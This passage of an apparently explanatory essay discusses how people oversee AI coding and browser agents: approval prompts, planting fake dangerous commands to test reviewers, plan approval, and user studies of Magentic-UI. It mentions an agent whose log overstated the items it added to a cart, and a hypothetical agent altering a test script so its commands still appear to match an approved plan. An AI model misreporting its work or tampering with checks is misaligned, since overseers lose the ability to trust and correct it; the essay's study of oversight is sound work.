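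Scheduled stops also come after the actions they cover. This works for a spreadsheet the agent can fill in again, but a person who discovers at step ten that the agent emailed the wrong client at step four can't unsend the email. Irreversible actions still need a prompt beforehand, whatever the schedule.

### Planting errors during ordinary work

Planted errors are useful outside experiments too. Airport security software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and shows screeners whether they caught them. Similarly, a coding agent could occasionally show a dangerous command that it will never run. If the developer rejected the command, the agent would reveal that it was a test and continue with the real one. If the developer approved it, the agent would show what they missed.

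Planting deliberate errors among the prompts makes errors less rare. Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day, two of them for wrong actions. Under the earlier formula for the best threshold, a person with a d' of 2.12 who considers approving a wrong action and rejecting a correct one equally bad would reject about 13% of the wrong actions. Planting eight more errors a day raises the share of wrong actions to about 5%, where the same person would reject about 37% of them. They would then catch about three real errors every four days instead of one. They would also reject roughly one correct action a day instead of one every eight days, because the planted errors make them more willing to reject actions without making them better at telling wrong actions from correct ones.

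Short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback had much the same effect in the baggage-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Feedback on planted errors would also make up for some of the feedback that developers never get on their bad approvals.

Planted errors also let the team measure a hit rate, which an approval log can't provide. Eight planted errors a day for 20 working days make 160, enough to estimate one person's hit rate to within about eight percentage points. The estimate applies to the planted errors, though, and real ones may be harder to spot. If every planted command deletes a home folder, developers will learn to recognise only those commands.

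A developer who skips checks to save effort may also not care about failing a test that does no damage. In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, people who lost more money the first time they accepted a bad message tended to break the rules less afterwards, but the correlation was weak (0.13). Missing a fictional deletion has no consequences unless a manager sees the score. If a manager does see it, developers might resent the tests or reject harmless commands to protect their record. A team would have to decide whether catching more errors is worth those side effects.

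### Approving a plan instead of each action

An agent can also present its whole plan for approval and then carry it out with few interruptions. People see far fewer plans than commands, and each plan is different, so they should habituate more slowly. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than commands, though perhaps only because plans need more changes.

An agent can make mistakes even when it follows a good plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. The researchers gave three tasks to 12 employees of a technology company who knew about agents but hadn't used this one.

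Even with all these controls, many of the results were wrong. When people asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in an incorrect answer. In another task, one person added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The person read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

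In a second study, another 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had been reasonable. Plan approval could lead to the same mistake, because a person who has just approved a sensible plan has good reason to trust the process.

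The researchers then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people used it and found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the display look like a clear success. With only 12 people, the accuracy result is imprecise, so a modest improvement remains possible.

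An agent could also prompt only when it departs from an approved plan. After the developer approves a plan to fix a bug and run the tests, the agent could continue without prompts until it tries something outside the plan, such as deleting a folder. Each prompt would then mean that the agent is about to do something the developer hadn't agreed to. This approach would still miss errors in the plan itself and commands that only appear to belong to it. For example, if the agent has altered the test script, running `npm test` would still match the plan, so the developer would see no prompt.
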